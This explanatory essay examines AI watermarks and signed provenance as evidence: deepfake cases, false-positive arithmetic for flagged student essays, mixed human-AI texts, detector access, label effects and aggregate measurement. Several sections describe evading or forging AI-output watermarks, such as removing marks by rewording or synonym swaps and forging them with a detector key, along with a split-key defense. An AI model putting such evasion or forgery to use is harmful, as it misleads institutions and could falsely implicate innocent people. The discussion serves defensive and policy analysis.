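A watermark can settle whether AI made a picture. In July 2026, one did so for a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell, whose long absence after a hospital stay had prompted speculation about his health. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the image and shared them on several platforms. Detecting the watermark doesn't show who made the image or who posted it first.

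The police would need the provider's records to find out who asked for the flood picture. Those records lead to an account, but several people may share it, or someone may have opened it under a false name. The platform's records and the bank account that received the donations are probably better evidence of who ran the appeal. That person could still say they had found the picture online and believed it was real, and no mark in the file can show whether that is true.

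The use of AI isn't what makes the appeal fraudulent either. A charity could illustrate an honest appeal with an AI-generated picture, and a fraudster could use a real photograph of a different flood.

A prosecution in Singapore shows how much a case can depend on evidence outside the file. TechSpot's *A man could face a decade in prison* (2026) reports that a man allegedly used Gemini to make a picture of a saltwater crocodile at a reservoir and sent it to a colleague, presumably as a joke. TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for AI crocodile picture* reports that the picture led to a search and that the authorities closed the reservoir. A watermark could confirm that Gemini made the picture. But prosecutors also have to show who sent it and what he knew or intended, and they are likely to learn far more about that from his phone and messages.

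Anthropic states that its watermark doesn't change who owns a text or who is legally responsible for it. People may still be tempted to blame the AI company, because a mark identifies the company much more easily than the person. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* points out that the mark also doesn't fulfil a publisher's separate duties under EU law.

### The disputed essay

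A university already knows which student handed in an essay. It needs to find out whether AI wrote it, and text watermarks are least reliable for that purpose.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The chance that a flagged essay was written by AI depends on how many students used AI.

| AI-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
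|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 90 | 890 | 90% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 99 | 179 | 45% |

The detector is equally accurate in both cases. When cheating is rare, though, there are so many honest essays that 1% of them outnumber the AI-written essays it catches. The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the detection rate is 80 times the false positive rate. If 10% of the essays are AI-written, the odds that a given essay is AI-written are 1 to 9 before the check, and a flag raises them to 80 to 9. If only 1% are AI-written, the odds start at 1 to 99 and a flag raises them to 80 to 99, so a flagged student is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

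A teacher could easily misread a 1% false positive rate as a 99% chance that the student cheated. Susser and colleagues see a serious chance of a similar mistake, in which a professor hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI-generated text and becomes too confident that the student cheated.

The risk to each student also adds up over a degree. If a student writes 40 essays without AI and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is about 33%. Brookings considers even a 1% false positive rate unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education.

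A stricter threshold would protect honest students but miss more cheating. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged only 3 in 100,000 human-written essays but caught only 20% of AI-written ones. If 100 of the 10,000 essays were AI-written, it would catch 20 of them and probably flag no honest students. That is better for a disciplinary process, even though the other 80 AI-written essays would go undetected.

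Teachers can't do this calculation for Claude's watermark. In August 2026 The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, and the company's help page on marking gives no rates either.

A flag is most useful when there is already other evidence. If a student has no drafts and can't explain the essay's argument, a teacher might reasonably put the chance of AI use at 50% before running the detector. A flag would then raise it to about 99%. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's textGrain report, similarly told 樊 that a watermark can serve as a lead for checking where a text came from. Running the detector on the essay again adds no evidence because it repeats the same calculation on the same words.

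### Proofreading, translation and quotation

The calculation above divides essays into AI-written and human-written, but many essays are a mixture. The 1% false positive rate applies only to essays with no watermarked words. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, a watermark detection is correct, but the ideas and argument are the student's.

Quotation can have the same effect. Suppose a 1,200-token essay about chatbots includes an attributed 400-token answer from one. If the chatbot uses the green-list scheme and 65% of the answer's tokens are green, the essay has 60 more green tokens than expected, and z is about 3.5. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate has a threshold of about 2.3, so it would flag the essay. Proofreading is less of a problem, because a few corrections rarely leave enough watermarked words to detect.

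These cases could easily outnumber the detector's own mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 essays break the rules and another 450 were translated with AI, which the university allows. At the same 80% detection rate, the detector flags 800 of the essays that break the rules, 360 of the translated ones and about 86 of the remaining 8,550. Only 64% of the flagged essays then break the rules, compared with 90% before.

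Signed records can be ambiguous too. Anthropic warns that when people use Claude to summarise text or convert files, the output can carry a mark even if the content came from somewhere else. A student who has Claude convert a hand-drawn diagram to another format could end up with a signed file that links the diagram to Claude.

The prompt would usually resolve the question, because "translate this" and "write me an essay" are very different requests. But the university can't get the prompt from a detector. According to Rijo, OpenAI's tool reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and reveals neither prompts nor conversations. That protects users' privacy, but students may have to share their own chat history to clear themselves.

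The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found similar ambiguity in pictures. Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The detector may have been wrong, or someone may have used an AI editing tool without the politician knowing. Either way, "made or edited" is too broad to support an accusation, because it covers both an invented scene and a real photograph with a small correction.

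### Who can check the result

Anyone can check a signed manifest with the signer's public key, so an accused person can run the same check as the accuser. Anthropic offers a free public checker for files that Claude has signed. Checking tools can still disagree, even about whether AI generated a file, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*.

Access to watermark detectors varies more. Google's image watermark now has a public detector, but only approved organisations can test for Claude's and ChatGPT's text watermarks. Even a public detector only gives users the provider's result, because the provider keeps the key secret.

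Restricting access to the detector is unfair to the student with the disputed essay. Educational organisations can apply to use Claude's detector, but individual students aren't among the groups Anthropic lists. The student therefore can't repeat the test, or run it on essays they wrote before chatbots existed to see whether it flags those too. A university that relies on a detector should at least give the student the score and the published error rates, and arrange a second test on their earlier work.

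### When innocent content carries a watermark

A watermark can also end up on content that the provider's system didn't make. Susser and colleagues explain that most current schemes use the same key to add and detect the watermark, so anyone who obtains the detector's key can mark new text. They could make an honest student's essay look AI-written, or make a company appear responsible for a defamatory text. Young and colleagues rate signed provenance, but not a watermark on its own, as resistant to forgery. Forging a valid signature requires the signer's private key or a flaw in a signing device, like the one in Nikon's Z6 III.

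A text watermark is designed to survive light editing, so it can also remain after an edit that changes the meaning. If someone inserted a real person's name into a harmless story about a thief, the detector would still correctly report that the provider's model was involved, even though the model didn't write the accusation.

Providers cite the risk of attack as a reason to keep text detectors closed. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a public detector would help an attacker. Access to the detector made little difference to removing a watermark, because rewording the text already removes it without a detector. Access did make forgery possible, especially if the detector returned detailed scores instead of a yes or no.

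One defense against forged watermarks is to split the watermark between two keys and publish only one. In untouched text, both halves should be about equally strong. A forger who uses the public detector can strengthen only the public half, and the provider can detect the imbalance with the private key. When the researchers who proposed this defense tested it, the strongest forgery method fooled the watermark test on almost every text, but the check for imbalance caught most of the forgeries. They conclude that the risk of publishing a detector is real but limited, and question whether providers need to keep their detectors fully private.

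The design would let students and journalists check text themselves, which is a large improvement. But while anyone could detect a forged watermark with the public key, only the provider could use the private key to show that it was forged. Someone falsely accused would therefore need the provider's help, so a provider that publishes the public key should also offer a quick way to dispute a result.

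### Evidence in courts and disciplinary hearings

As of December 2026, no widely reported court ruling or disciplinary decision appears to have depended on a C2PA manifest or a statistical watermark. Susser and colleagues discuss the use of watermarks at trial as a hypothetical. They think a court could handle the evidence reasonably well, because lawyers would have to explain it, experts could challenge it and a judge would oversee the process. They also note that courts sometimes misread forensic evidence. A university hearing usually has much less expertise available.

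Whether a flag is sufficient evidence also depends on the standard of proof. In many civil cases and disciplinary hearings, an allegation must be more likely true than not. In the 10,000-essay example, a flag alone would meet that standard if 10% of the essays were AI-written, because 90% of the flags would be correct, but a university that relied on flags alone would punish 90 innocent students. If 1% were AI-written, a flag alone would not meet the standard. It shouldn't satisfy a criminal court in either case.

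A signature avoids this statistical problem, but the weaknesses that *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* describes would cause trouble in court. If two approved tools disagree about a file, each side can present the one that helps its case. A credential that was valid at signing may also fail the check by the time of the trial.

Institutions already punish people for other traces of AI. Susser and colleagues describe how arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, began using invented references as grounds for banning authors. They criticise this as another attempt to judge individual documents, and they expect invented references to disappear as AI improves. But unlike a watermark, an invented reference is a fault in the paper whoever wrote it, so arXiv doesn't need to prove that AI was involved.

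### How labels change what people believe

Most people who see a labeled post decide within seconds whether to believe it, and experiments suggest that many treat an AI label as a sign that the post's claim is false.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Participants judged whether claims in social media posts were true. Some claims were true and some false, and each came with an AI-generated or human-made picture. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on the AI-generated pictures, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

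| Post | Effect of having labels in the feed |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | People believed it less |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | People believed it less |
| False claim, human-made picture | People believed it more |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear difference |

People rejected false claims with AI-generated pictures slightly more often when the picture had a label (84.9%) than when it didn't (82.1%). But overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. People also continued to rely on labels when some of them were wrong.

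The old flood photograph reposted as news is human-made, so it correctly gets no label, but the result suggests that labels on other posts could make people more likely to believe its false caption. However, participants in the experiment knew they were judging whether claims were true, which people scrolling through a feed may not think about. The researchers also had to rewrite the captions of misleading posts to get enough true claims with AI-generated pictures, so those posts may have been less natural than the others.

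*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier research found the same effect with misinformation warnings. When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even if the policy is explained to them. The paper also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them to either a person or AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of the two. Partial labelling, which people see on platforms today, may therefore affect trust more than labelling everything or nothing.

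Results for text are mixed. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of UK adults saw an article with an AI label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects, and some earlier experiments had found no significant effect on credibility. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi that offers a possible reason for the loss of trust. Labels lowered trust even in true or human-written headlines, because people assumed that AI had written the whole text. A label on an article that AI only proofread or translated could mislead readers in the same way.

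### Measuring AI content in the aggregate

In August 2026, Susser and colleagues proposed avoiding many of these problems by measuring AI use across a body of work instead of judging each text. A university could estimate how much of its students' work AI wrote and, if the share is high, change how it sets and grades assignments without accusing anyone. They argue that a weak watermark is good enough for this, because individual errors matter much less in a large total.

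The arithmetic supports them if the university knows the detector's error rates. It can subtract the expected false positives and correct for the essays that the detector misses:

AI-written share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With 890 flags among 10,000 essays, the estimated share of AI-generated essays is (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10%, and chance variation would change it by only about 0.7 percentage points either way. The flags give a very good estimate of the overall share, but they are a poor basis for punishment because 90 of them fall on innocent students.

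The estimate becomes much less reliable when those rates are wrong. Suppose 10% of the essays are AI-written, but students have replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms and the detector now catches only 17% of them. It flags 260 essays in all, and a university that still assumes 80% detection would estimate that AI wrote only 2% of the essays. If instead half of the AI-written essays came from services without a watermark and the detector caught 80% of the rest, the estimate would be about 5%. Many universities outside the EU would face this problem, because OpenAI doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text there by default.

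Susser and colleagues suggest that a watermark detector is largely calibrated from the start, because the provider controls both the mark and the detector. That is true for false positives, but the detection rate also depends on how much people edit the text, which the provider doesn't control. To measure that rate, a university would need essays whose history it already knows, such as essays by volunteers who use AI as they normally would.

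The argument about incentives is more convincing. Removing the watermark takes effort, and students have little reason to bother if nobody will be punished. But the university has to run every essay through the detector to count the watermarked ones, so it could later look up individual results. Students would have good reason to trust the promise of no punishment only if someone removed the names before the check and deleted the individual results afterwards.

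Access to the content is another obstacle. A university has all its students' essays, and a music streaming service has its whole catalogue, but outside researchers see only what a platform shows them. A streaming service could measure the share of AI-generated music in each genre and use that to decide how to recommend songs or pay artists. It might not want to publish the figure if listeners or musicians would object.

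arXiv may be a better place to start, because it has already made a decision of this kind. It stopped accepting survey and position papers in computer science before peer review after a surge in AI-written submissions, but had to judge the increase from rough signs. Watermark counts could show which fields have the same problem, and whether a new rule reduces it.
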